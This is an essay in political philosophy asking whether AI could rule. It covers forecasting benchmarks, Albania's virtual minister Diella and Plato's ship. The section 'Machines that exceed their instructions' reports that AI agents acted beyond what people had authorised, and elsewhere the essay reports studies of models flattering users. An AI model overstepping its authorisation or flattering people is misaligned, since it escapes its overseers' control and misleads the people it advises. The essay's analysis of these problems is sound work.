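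Berlin's claim is about ability, and it is less absolute than it first appears. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, describes the view that politics has no general laws like those of nature as a key part of Berlin's thought. But Berlin also insisted that the gift for political judgment is ordinary and empirical, not magical, and allowed that a science of politics might be possible in principle, though very far off. His description of the data also fits machine learning surprisingly well, because a neural network combines huge numbers of weak signals without anyone naming them, which no program did to much effect in 1957.

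Berlin's evidence for a gift of political judgment is also weak, because he identified the people who had it by their success. If 1,000 ministers each made ten decisions with even odds, about one of them would get all ten right by luck, and historians would probably credit him with good judgment. Berlin noticed that men of good judgment seem to be lucky rather often, but said only that this was worth pondering.

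### What a machine might not grasp or care about

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but that nobody ought to give them such tasks. He therefore thought that the debate about ability missed the point. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach a correct decision, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction as one between *deciding*, which a programmer can automate, and *choosing*, which takes judgment. Weizenbaum had published ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in 1966, and it worried him that people who used it believed it was intelligent.

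John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book and read it as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had written the opposite, and that he saw no way to set a limit, in principle, on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experiences that must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. This is a claim about understanding. For example, a machine might have read every account of losing a child, but it would have no experience of being a parent or a child.

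The two men also disagreed about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no good objection to machine therapists if they cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. That concern would remain even if the machine understood them perfectly.

Weizenbaum gave two reasons against handing over such decisions. The first was that people had no way of making computers wise *now*, and so ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom *now*. That reason would no longer apply if a later machine were wise. The second, that the grounds on which a computer decides are unacceptable, was meant to hold always. A machine that predicted which rebels would return to violence, partly from how they walked, might be right more often than any panel of officers, but a prisoner could not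 defend himself against evidence drawn from his gait.

This is a good reason not to punish people on such grounds, but it is harder to extend to government as a whole. The statesmen Berlin describes, such as Bismarck, cannot explain their decisions either, so an objection to hidden grounds seems to rule them out along with the machine. Weizenbaum would have to add that people can trust a person's unexplained judgment because they share that person's kind of life. That may be true of a village elder, but it is less obviously true of a Prussian aristocrat deciding what to do about Catholics or factory workers.

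In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Canadian philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith emphasized stakes. He built on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland, who had complained that computers "don't give a damn". Smith distinguished *reckoning*, working with representations without any commitment to whether they match the world, from *judgment*, dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He held that a system capable of judgment must direct its thinking at the world itself, tell a thing from its description and the actual from the merely possible, and care about these differences.

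Suppose an army reports that the rebels have handed in their rifles. A president who dreads a second massacre sends somebody to count them. A reckoning system might simply record the report and continue. Its designers could program it to order a count whenever a report matters a great deal. Smith would answer that it was then comparing one representation with another, still without caring whether there were any rifles. But if the system ordered a count every time a careful president would, its lack of concern would not change the decision. Smith's claim bears on premise 4 only if people check because they care, and no instruction or training can make a machine check as well as they do.

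Caring can also make judgment worse. A president whose brother died in the war may refuse a pardon that would save thousands of lives. For the same reason, courts expect judges to step aside from cases that involve their relatives. Smith's ideal avoids this problem because it calls for concern without partiality, but he admitted that people often fall short of it. For government, it matters how often they do, and how bad the results are compared with a machine's mistakes.

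### Formulas that beat experts

People did not always contrast judgment with calculation. Condorcet, who discovered the voting cycles, thought calculation was the foundation of judgment, and his contemporaries saw feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius. Arithmetic lost this prestige after machines began doing it. This is some reason to suspect that critics define judgment as whatever machines cannot yet do.

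The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave a more direct reason for doubting the value of judgment. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he collected about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on matters such as students' grades, whether prisoners on parole would reoffend, and how patients would respond to treatment. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin predicted new university students' grades from two figures, their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors who also had the results of further tests and an interview with each student did no better.

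William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were still more accurate than the more experienced experts, and their advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the people concerned.

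Inconsistency explains a good part of this. Suppose an expert has a sound rule that would typically miss by 6 points, and that tiredness, mood and the previous case add random errors of about 8 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add (6² + 8² = 10²), so she typically misses by 10 points. A formula that copied her rule would typically miss by only 6, even though it contained nothing she didn't know. Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970, when he built formulas that imitated clinicians' diagnoses from a personality test. The formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians.

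These results are hard to extend from diagnosis to statecraft. A formula needs many similar cases with recorded outcomes, and a president may see only one civil war in her life. People also disagree about what counts as a good peace, while everyone in a parole study agrees on what counts as reoffending. Finally, the formulas only made predictions, after people had chosen what to predict, what to measure and what to do with the answer.

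Meehl himself described a further limit. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl thought that clinicians see such exceptions far more often than they occur, and the studies suggest he was right about clinics. Such exceptions are probably more common in politics. If the rebel commander dies on the third day of the president's week, no formula based on past amnesties will account for his death.

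Meehl's findings may still apply to statesmen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical formulas that extrapolated from past trends. Tetlock studied commentators and advisers rather than rulers, and forecasting is only part of governing. But Berlin defined political judgment largely as a gift for guessing how things will turn out, and Tetlock's results suggest that many people who seem to have this gift lack it.

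### Systems that learn from human writing

Oakeshott and Weizenbaum wrote when computers followed rules that somebody had typed in. Today's language models instead learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and then from examples and ratings of good answers. A president could describe her rebels to one, and it would discuss them sensibly, though nobody had programmed it to deal with that war. This is a strong reply to Oakeshott, because learning from examples and corrections is more like an apprenticeship than like reading a rule book. Aristotle advised people to heed the sayings of the old and experienced even without proof, and a language model has absorbed many such sayings. But his reason was that experience had given those people an eye to see correctly, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model acquires that eye along with the sayings.

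The reply has less force against Smith, who wrote after the success of neural networks. He credited them with registering far more detail than human concepts can, but still classed what they did as reckoning.

Forecasting provides the best evidence that machines can have wise judgment. In the seasonal cups run by the website Metaculus, entrants give probabilities for several dozen events over a few months, and Metaculus scores them once the outcomes are known. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. In 2026 an AI system won one of the cups. Luck plays some part in a single win over a few dozen questions, but luck alone is unlikely to explain two strong results within about a year.

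A larger test, ForecastBench, compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, and the best model had 0.101. Answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. Based on the models' rate of improvement, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, projected a tie for late 2026.

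These results bear on the part of judgment that Berlin stressed, but they cover less of it than they seem to, because the organisers write the questions. Entrants might be asked to estimate the chance that a ceasefire will hold until June. No tournament scores the ability to notice that the ceasefire matters less than whether the rebels' fields will be planted in time, which a president also needs.

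Evidence about moral advice is weaker. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on the same 50 dilemmas in his New York Times column. The result is impressive because Appiah is a serious standard of comparison. But the participants had no particular expertise in ethics, and they rated the advice only by reading it, so the study doesn't show how well it would work if followed.

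In another study from 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested consistency by giving moral dilemmas to several language models and to samples of several hundred Americans, and varying the wording. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. If the president asked such a model whether to pardon the rebels, it might say no, and it might also say no if she asked whether to refuse the pardon. The human participants did not have this bias. The models also favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. The researchers traced both tendencies to the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them.

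The formulas in Meehl's studies beat experts largely because they gave the same answer to the same facts every time. Language models can handle cases that no formula covers, but they lose some of that consistency because their answers depend on wording that should make no difference. So the success of the formulas is not evidence that a language model would judge better than a president.

Flattery is a more serious fault in a ruler or an adviser. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues described personal conflicts to 11 models, first from one side and then from the other. In 48% of cases, the model told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. A mediator who did the same with the president and the rebel commander might please both and leave each more certain of being right. In a related study with about 1,600 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that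 people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair it. These participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures advice by how much people like it. It applies only partly to the comparison with Appiah, because the participants there were reading advice addressed to strangers, so any flattery was not aimed at them. A machine that ruled would be less prone to flattery than a chatbot, which developers train partly on users' approval. But if developers trained the ruling machine on citizens' approval, the problem would recur on a much larger scale.

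Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested how well models cope when a familiar question changes. In medical examination questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A student who understood the medicine should have scored almost as well as before. The six models' scores fell by between about 9 and 38 percentage points, which suggests that they had partly been recognising a familiar pattern. The models designed to reason at length before answering lost the least. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well do better. However, governments can face much greater surprises than an altered examination question, such as a coup.

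### Pardoning the rebels

The president's decision involves three kinds of work, and the evidence about machines differs for each. Much of the work is *prediction*. Suppose her analysts expect that a new war would kill 20,000 people and give her the following estimates.

| Decision | Chance of a new war within five years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pardon everyone | 20% | 4,000 |
| Pardon the fighters, try 30 commanders | 35% | 7,000 |
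| Try everyone the army can catch | 50% | 10,000 |

A machine might produce better percentages than her advisers. It would have to correct for the fact that governments tend to offer amnesties when rebels are still strong, so the outcomes of past amnesties partly reflect the rebels' strength. Good analysts make this kind of correction too, and a machine seems capable of the whole task.

The table does not show her how to do the *weighing*. Putting the 30 commanders on trial is expected to lead to 3,000 more deaths than pardoning everyone, or 100 per commander. A president who counted only deaths would pardon them all. The families of the 600 villagers may answer that a state that makes a deal not to punish murder has failed in its first duty to its citizens. A machine can calculate how many more deaths to expect from each trial, and it can point out that she accepted a different trade-off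 last year. But as with the orchard and the swimming pool, there may be no correct exchange rate between lives and justice, and skill at forecasting would not help the machine find one.

Judgment at this stage also includes noticing that the list of options is too short. South Africa faced a similar choice at the end of apartheid, between trials that might wreck the settlement and a blanket amnesty that would leave the crimes hidden. It offered amnesty only for political crimes, and only to individuals who fully disclosed what they had done. Of the 7,112 people who applied, 849 received it. Negotiators arrived at this by arguing over what each side could accept. A language model can suggest conditional amnesties today because its training data includes accounts of South Africa's. It is harder to know whether one would have suggested the idea in 1993, without that example to draw on.

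The third kind of work is *commitment*. A pardon is a promise, and its effect depends on whether the rebels believe it. The 20% estimate assumes they do. If they think a later government will arrest them, they will bury their rifles instead of surrendering them, and the risk may be as high as with trials. The president can make her promise more believable by staking something on it, such as her reputation or her alliance with the generals. She will also have to keep it even when a pardoned man kills again and the families protest.

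A machine has no reputation or career to lose, so it would have no reason to break the promise to win an election. Its word might be more reliable than any politician's if nobody could alter its software. But if somebody could, the rebels would have to ask whether that person would keep the promise. They would also be relying on something that suffers nothing if it betrays them. Smith's point about stakes therefore matters in practice. When a decision depends on other people's cooperation, as with pardons, treaties and currencies, it matters that whoever makes it has something to lose.

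### Three conclusions that people confuse

The arguments support different conclusions about premise 4, and people who reject one of them often suppose that they have established another.

One conclusion is that *machines lack judgment*. Smith may be right about this even if machines decide very well, because he required judgment to include concern for the world, not just good results. By his standard, premise 4 might hold for forecasts but not for promises. The experiments on flattery and wording support the narrower claim that several recent systems lacked judgment in an everyday sense, because they told people what they wanted to hear and changed their advice when the wording of the question changed. This is evidence about those particular systems and their training, and better training could correct these faults.

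Another is that *judgment is overrated*. Meehl, Grove and Tetlock make a good case for this where people repeatedly make the same kind of prediction. Anyone who accepts it should trust a simple formula over a wise-sounding expert or machine. This conclusion helps premise 4 by lowering the standard, since the best human rulers may owe more to luck than Berlin believed. But it doesn't show that a formula could weigh what the president weighs or make the promise she makes.

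The remaining possibility is that *judgment is real but not exclusively human*. Some of the critics leave room for this view. Aristotle reported the view that animals have a share of practical wisdom, Berlin called political judgment an empirical skill, and Smith took care not to claim that only people could have judgment. Weizenbaum is the hardest to reconcile with it, because he thought a computer would stay alien to some human affairs however intelligent it became. However, a machine having some degree of the skill would not be enough.

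Premise 4 requires a machine to match the best rulers, and there is little evidence that one can. Forecasting tournaments show that machines can rival very good human forecasters on questions that other people have chosen. No comparable test exists for deciding what to do about a war. Researchers could give a machine and some experienced statesmen the papers that a past leader had and ask what each would have done, provided the machine had not already read about the outcome. They could also check whether the machine gave the same answer when the leader's opponents asked the question. But they could score only the decision the leader took, because nobody knows what would have followed from the others.

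## Does the machine rule, or the people behind it?

Rebels who accept a pardon from a machine have to wonder who could alter its software. Their worry concerns premise 5, that the machine would rule rather than the people who build or own it. Wiener rejected that premise in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. After quoting Dubarle, he wrote that governing machines were "helpless by themselves" and that nobody need fear one taking control of humanity on its own. He feared that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders would control their populations without machines, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

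Both sides in the Cold War were studying how to apply game theory to their conflict. Wiener believed that each therefore already had a sort of *machine à gouverner*, made up of men who formed policy by a mechanical technique. A water commissioner could govern the drought city in the same way without a computer, if she ranked the districts by litres saved per complaint and cut off their water in that order.

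Wiener called the machine helpless because it could not yet account for the vast range of things people might do. He thought it could dominate only a society whose members had become so alike that their differences no longer mattered. But his reason concerns how well a machine predicts, while premise 5 concerns whose decisions people end up obeying. A crude machine could rule a city if the people there always obeyed it, and someone could still use a brilliant machine as a tool. Better forecasting since 1950 therefore does not by itself refute Wiener.

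### Hiding behind the machine

*Le Monde* returned to Dubarle's phrase on 11 October 1980, in an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trained France's senior civil servants. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprints it alongside Dubarle's article. France then had 120,000 automated files, and the average French person appeared in 200 of them. Kalfon thought a computer was capable of anything except scheming. People always devise the questions it answers, and a governing machine makes its owners more effective but no wiser.

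He worried most about the belief that such machines are infallible. They break down and wear, he noted, yet people would like them always to be right. He concluded that man gives up his freedom when he hides behind a machine that cannot be responsible for anything. By "man" he meant citizens as well as officials, since he held people responsible for the choices they let others make in their name. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to modern technology, blamed a narrower set of people when it reprinted the article in 2021. People in France then had to show a code on their phones to enter many public places, and the group wrote that a technocracy was hiding behind the screens.

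Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear case of officials hiding in this way. Software compared what welfare claimants had reported earning with their annual income in tax records, which it spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide her 26,000 dollars by 26 and calculate an income of 1,000 dollars for each fortnight she was out of work. She would then receive a demand to repay her benefits unless she could prove the software wrong.

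A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned before it began that the averaging had no basis in law. The software did what officials had designed it to do, so a machine had not ruled those claimants. But a claimant who phoned to complain might well have found nobody who would admit to deciding that she owed the money.

### Albania's virtual minister

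Albania made the boldest official claim so far that a machine would decide. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet member called Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents. Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award all of them. If it had done so without human approval, a machine would have ruled a small but lucrative part of Albania's government.

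Diella was not on the list of cabinet members that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Begaj's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), so a person was legally responsible for the machine from the start.

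On 18 September the government played a video of Diella to parliament, in which the avatar said it had no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote. The avatar's face and voice are those of the actor Anila Bisha, who has sued the government, saying that she licensed them for one year and only for the chatbot. The government rejects her claim.

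Rama has also described Diella's job in a way that is hard to reconcile with awarding every tender. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes him as saying that his government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions, and that Diella would process data and give quick answers. This would make Diella an adviser, but an adviser can have a great deal of power even if somebody else signs the contract. If 20 companies bid to build a pumping station and the software forwards three bids to an official, she chooses the winner only after the software has eliminated 17 companies.

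Somebody also has to tell the software what a good bid is. Suppose it scores two bids for the pumping station out of 100.

| | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper bid | 100 | 60 | 88 | 80 |
| Better-built bid | 80 | 90 | 83 | 85 |

Suppose software scores two bids on price and quality. The cheaper bid wins if price counts for 70% of the total, and the better-built bid wins if price counts for half. An official who has seen the bids could therefore pick the winner by choosing the weights, even though software can't take bribes. Using software prevents this only if somebody sets the weights before the bids arrive and other people can check that nobody has changed them.

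The published record suggests that Diella has not decided any tenders. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a true decision-making role, and in February 2026 *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026) reported that it remained a chatbot. The figures in Diella's own video message of November 2026, covered in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, were all for work on the portal: more than three million interactions with users and 160,000 documents issued with an official seal. The message called procurement reform a new task. When Diella seals a document for somebody who qualifies for it, it is administering a fixed rule, as the machine does when it applies the water ordinance.

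Ministers were still describing AI in procurement as a goal more than a year after the announcement:

- In March 2026 Rama wanted the modernisation of procurement through AI finished by 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).
- The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave the autumn of the following year as her target in an undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. On 7 October 2026 the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* had her saying that it would start that autumn.
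- In remarks that 24 Orë's *Rama* carried in November 2026, Rama called procurement done entirely by AI a dream of his, and said it was complicated but that his government was working on it.
- Later that month he announced another system, Gjoni, which would "soon appear in this field" beside Diella, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

He added that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. That is a sensible safeguard, but it implies that a machine's freedom from bribes is not enough to make people trust the result.

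Meanwhile prosecutors had begun investigating officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella and runs the state's digital systems. In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest, as NOA's *Përfundon procesi për masat e AKSHI-t* (2025) reported. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), summarising an inquiry by a network of investigative journalists, reported in August that the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges, but that prosecutors had not indicted any of them. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In early September,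 according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, the investigation was continuing and no court had convicted anyone.

These accusations may turn out to be false, but they describe methods that an incorruptible evaluator would not stop. Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. A machine that scores bids perfectly can't help someone who is too frightened to bid. It also can't detect from the bids alone whether officials wrote the specification with one company in mind.

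Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País in February 2026 that it was too early to judge Diella, which was meant to detect irregularities and check whether companies qualify to bid. That is fair, and software of this kind might well catch some fraud. But Albania has not yet tested premise 5, because people made every procurement decision on record.

### Who would have held the seat?

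Software has also appeared to stand for election. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* contrasts Diella with these earlier avatars, which were supposed to propose policies or track what voters wanted. In three of the best-known cases, a human would have taken office.

| Election | What voters saw | Who would have held office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | A humanoid robot that would evaluate residents' requests | Michihito Matsuda | Third place, about 4,000 votes |
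| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | VIC, a chatbot built on ChatGPT | Victor Miller | About 3% of the primary vote |
| Member of Parliament for Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve, an avatar that talked to voters | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 votes |

Each man promised to let software guide him, but voters could not have made him keep the promise. If VIC had recommended closing a fire station and Miller had disagreed, Miller would still have held the mayor's vote. At most, he would have been a person choosing to obey a machine, and he could have stopped at any time.

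The Cheyenne campaign also involved OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It cut off Miller's access because it judged that he had broken its rules on political campaigning. OpenAI had good reasons to keep its product out of elections, but it could also cut off a mayor's access or, less visibly, change the model the mayor consulted. A town that elected VIC would have depended on Miller's willingness to obey it and on OpenAI's decisions about the model behind it.

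Surveys about replacing politicians with AI rarely mention the people behind the machine. In 2019 IE University found that a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country. In the 2021 survey, 51% of respondents supported replacing at least some national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to their data. The questions differed, so the results do not show that support doubled in two years. Neither question covered who should own the AI.

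IE University linked the 2019 result to people's growing mistrust of governments and politicians. This is plausible, because someone who thinks the council is corrupt need only believe the machine would be less corrupt. But a single survey cannot establish it, since people who distrust politicians may also differ from others in age, education or familiarity with computers. Distrust can also reduce support for machine rule when people consider who is behind the machine. Reporter.gr noted that Albanians responded to Rama's announcement by writing on social media that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania.

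### The state as an artificial agent

So far the evidence favours Wiener. The main reply is that people have lived under artificial rulers for centuries, and that these rulers also do nothing without human help. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the state an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, larger and stronger than a natural one. In his account, sovereignty is the artificial soul that gives the state motion, and magistrates are its joints.

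The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman developed the idea in *The Handover* (2023). He argued that modern states and corporations are artificial agents that people created to make decisions for them, and that people have therefore already gone through something like the arrival of powerful AI. States and corporations can own property, make promises and outlive everybody who works for them. In 2015 the British government paid off bonds that had refinanced debts going back partly to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Britain still owed that money even though no living person had borrowed it. Runciman was especially concerned about what will happen when states and corporations use AI.

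A critic could reply that "Britain owes money" is only shorthand for what some people owe others. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a reason to think it is more than that. Suppose the drought city's three councillors agree that they should ration water if two things are true: the reservoir will run dry before the rains, and rationing would prevent it.

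| | Will the reservoir run dry? | Would rationing prevent it? | Should the city ration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for rationing, but a majority rejects rationing itself. A council that wants to be consistent might vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. The councillors' votes and the procedure they adopted would then commit the council to rationing water, although two of its three members think it should not. List and Pettit concluded that some groups have judgments of their own, which nobody can infer from the members' judgments on the same question.

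If this is right, Wiener's contrast between a helpless machine and the people who use it is too simple. A state is also helpless without people, yet it makes sense to say that it governs. So a machine's need for engineers, electricity and obedient officials does not prove that it could not govern.

But a state and a machine need people in different ways. AlgorithmWatch maintains that a state is not a machine, that only animals, usually humans, can do politics, and that Hobbes himself recognised how much the state relies on human agency. The people who make up a state can refuse to do what it requires. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, could not get clear orders about the crowd at his Berlin checkpoint, and he opened the gate. Had software controlled the gate, the outcome would have depended on what somebody had programmed it to do, and a state has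 fewer people who can refuse as machines do more of its work.

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes also discussed things that cannot act for themselves. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have a representative, such as an overseer, who acts on its behalf. The bridge cannot authorise anything, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. Under Albania's decree, Diella is much like Hobbes's bridge, and Rama is its overseer.

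The historian Jill Lepore, who published a book on the artificial state in 2026, uses the phrase in another sense. In *The New Yorker* in 2024, she described it as a digital communications infrastructure that political strategists and private companies use to organise and automate political debate. Lepore's artificial state, unlike Runciman's, has owners and users who could in principle be named. Her account is closer to Wiener's because it describes some people using the machinery to gain power over others.

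### Machines that exceed their instructions

A few pages before his reply to Dubarle, Wiener allowed for a different kind of machine, one whose behaviour can change as it learns. He wrote that its builders can control it either with a *preference*, which makes some behaviour more likely but leaves other behaviour possible, or with a *constraint*, which fixes the behaviour so that learning cannot change it. He warned that a chess machine "may change without notice" into one that does something else entirely if its builders do not make the rules of chess a constraint.

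The distinction between preferences and constraints applies well to current AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers train them to stay within their instructions, and training mostly produces what Wiener called preferences. Withholding a passcode from an agent is closer to a constraint. A preference that almost always holds can still fail often if agents act often enough. If a city's agents take 100,000 actions a day and stay within their authority 99.9% of the time, they exceed it about 100 times a day.

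In 2026 leading AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. It is therefore no longer accurate to call such machines helpless, if that means they do only what they are told, and Wiener was right to include the qualification "so far".

However, exceeding instructions is much less than ruling. A clerk who reads files without permission has escaped his employer's control for an afternoon, but nobody takes orders from him. To rule a city, a machine would need people to comply with its decisions for months or years, as well as electricity, computers and people to make repairs. It might get that compliance by persuading or paying people, so the difference may not last. But agents that exceed their scope today still run on equipment that companies own and can switch off once they notice the problem.

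Such incidents also do little to help the argument for machine rule. An agent that ignores its owners meets half of premise 5, because its owners no longer decide. But it also gives people less reason to expect it to pursue society's stated aims, as premise 3 requires. The city has no assurance that a machine that obeys nobody will keep the hospital supplied. Perfect obedience would not amount to machine rule either, because whoever could instruct the machine would rule.

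### Between an instrument and a ruler

Robodebt suggests a possibility other than a machine that is merely somebody's tool or one that serves nobody. The officials who designed it did not examine each claimant's case, and the software had no purposes of its own, so in many cases it is hard to find anyone who decided. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" in *The Human Condition* (1958), and warned that it can be among the cruellest forms of rule because there is no one to hold responsible.

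A city could end up ruled by nobody just because its machine issues too many orders to check. Suppose the machine sends the water commissioner 600 orders at eight in the morning, and she has until noon to cancel any of them. That gives her 24 seconds for each, so she will probably let nearly all of them stand, including some she would have cancelled if she had read them properly. The engineers who wrote the software don't know which streets it has cut off that day. Every order carries the commissioner's authority, but neither she nor the engineers chose which streets would lose water, and if the software only carries out calculations, the machine didn't choose either.

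One way to find out who rules in such a city is to ask whose wishes could change the result. If the northern districts would get their water back because the mayor wanted them to, he has power over the machine, even if he never touches it. If the engineers could spare a district without anyone noticing, they have power too. If the allocation would stay the same whatever any of them wanted, the machine's decisions are independent of them in practice, whether or not it is an agent in the philosopher's sense. The answer can differ between decisions. For example, the mayor may control how much water the factories get but have no influence over the order in which the streets lose theirs.

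A machine could also hold power as a trustee. The British government sets an inflation target for the Bank of England, whose monetary policy committee chooses interest rates without instructions from ministers. Ministers often dislike the committee's decisions, so it is more than their tool, but Parliament could abolish it, so it is not sovereign. Similarly, a city could fix its machine's aims in a charter and prevent any one person from altering the software. This arrangement would give premise 5 the best chance of being true, at least for the decisions the charter covers.

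Preventing interference with the machine would also make its mistakes harder to correct. Suppose five separate bodies hold keys to the software, and four must agree to any change. A contractor who wanted to spare his district would have to corrupt four of them. But if a fault in the software left the hospital short of water, any two bodies could block the repair, perhaps because the fault benefited the people they represented. A single body could block it if the city required all five to agree. If the city let any one of them act alone, repairs would be quick, but the contractor would need only one accomplice.

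## Does deciding better give a right to rule?

Suppose the drought city solves all these problems. Its machine forecasts well, has the facts it needs, pursues aims that residents recognise as theirs, judges as well as the best statesman, and does not take instructions from any contractor or mayor. It orders a laundry to close for a month. The owner thinks the order is probably wise but asks why she has to obey it. According to premise 6, the machine has a right to rule her because it decides better than anyone else. Plato gave the classic defence of this idea in a story about a ship.

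### Plato's navigator

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation and they claim that nobody can teach it. They beg the owner for the helm, drug him, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the real navigator, who has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, as a useless stargazer. On the usual reading, the owner stands for the people, the sailors for politicians, and the navigator for the philosopher, who ought to steer.

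Plato's story is persuasive about steering, since few passengers would want to vote on the depth of a reef. But the navigator's skill is in reaching a port, not in choosing which port to sail for. The ship also has an owner, and the sailors pester him for the helm because he has the right to decide who steers. That right doesn't come from skill, so a navigator who seized the helm would be taking someone else's ship, even though he might bring everyone home safely.

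Estlund uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the mistake of inferring a right to command from superior knowledge. A doctor may know that her neighbour should eat less salt, but she can't order him to. An emergency can justify taking control, whether or not the person who takes it is more skilled. A passenger may grab the wheel when the driver falls asleep, even if she normally drives worse than he does, but she has to give it back once he is fit to drive. An emergency might therefore justify a machine in running the pumps for a night, but not in ruling the city.

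In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund proposed that nobody has legitimate power over other people without a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. "Qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views, so a bigot cannot block a law by rejecting the justification for it.

Estlund argues that rule by the educated fails this requirement, because reasonable people can dispute who the wise are. Suppose the city gave graduates two votes each and most graduates lived in the south. They might know more about water but share a blind spot about the northern districts that no examination would reveal. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) groups such complaints under the label "technocrats are people, too" and notes that several apply less easily to computers.

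A machine belongs to neither district, and the city can publish its record. A northern resident might have no reasonable grounds to deny that the machine forecasts better than the council. But Estlund requires a justification for its *power* that she could accept. She might reasonably doubt that its training data represented her district fairly, or that good forecasts qualify it to choose between an orchard and a swimming pool. Estlund thinks democracy can meet this requirement because justifying it does not require anyone to rank the citizens. Its defenders only have to claim that voting tends to produce better decisions than choosing at random.

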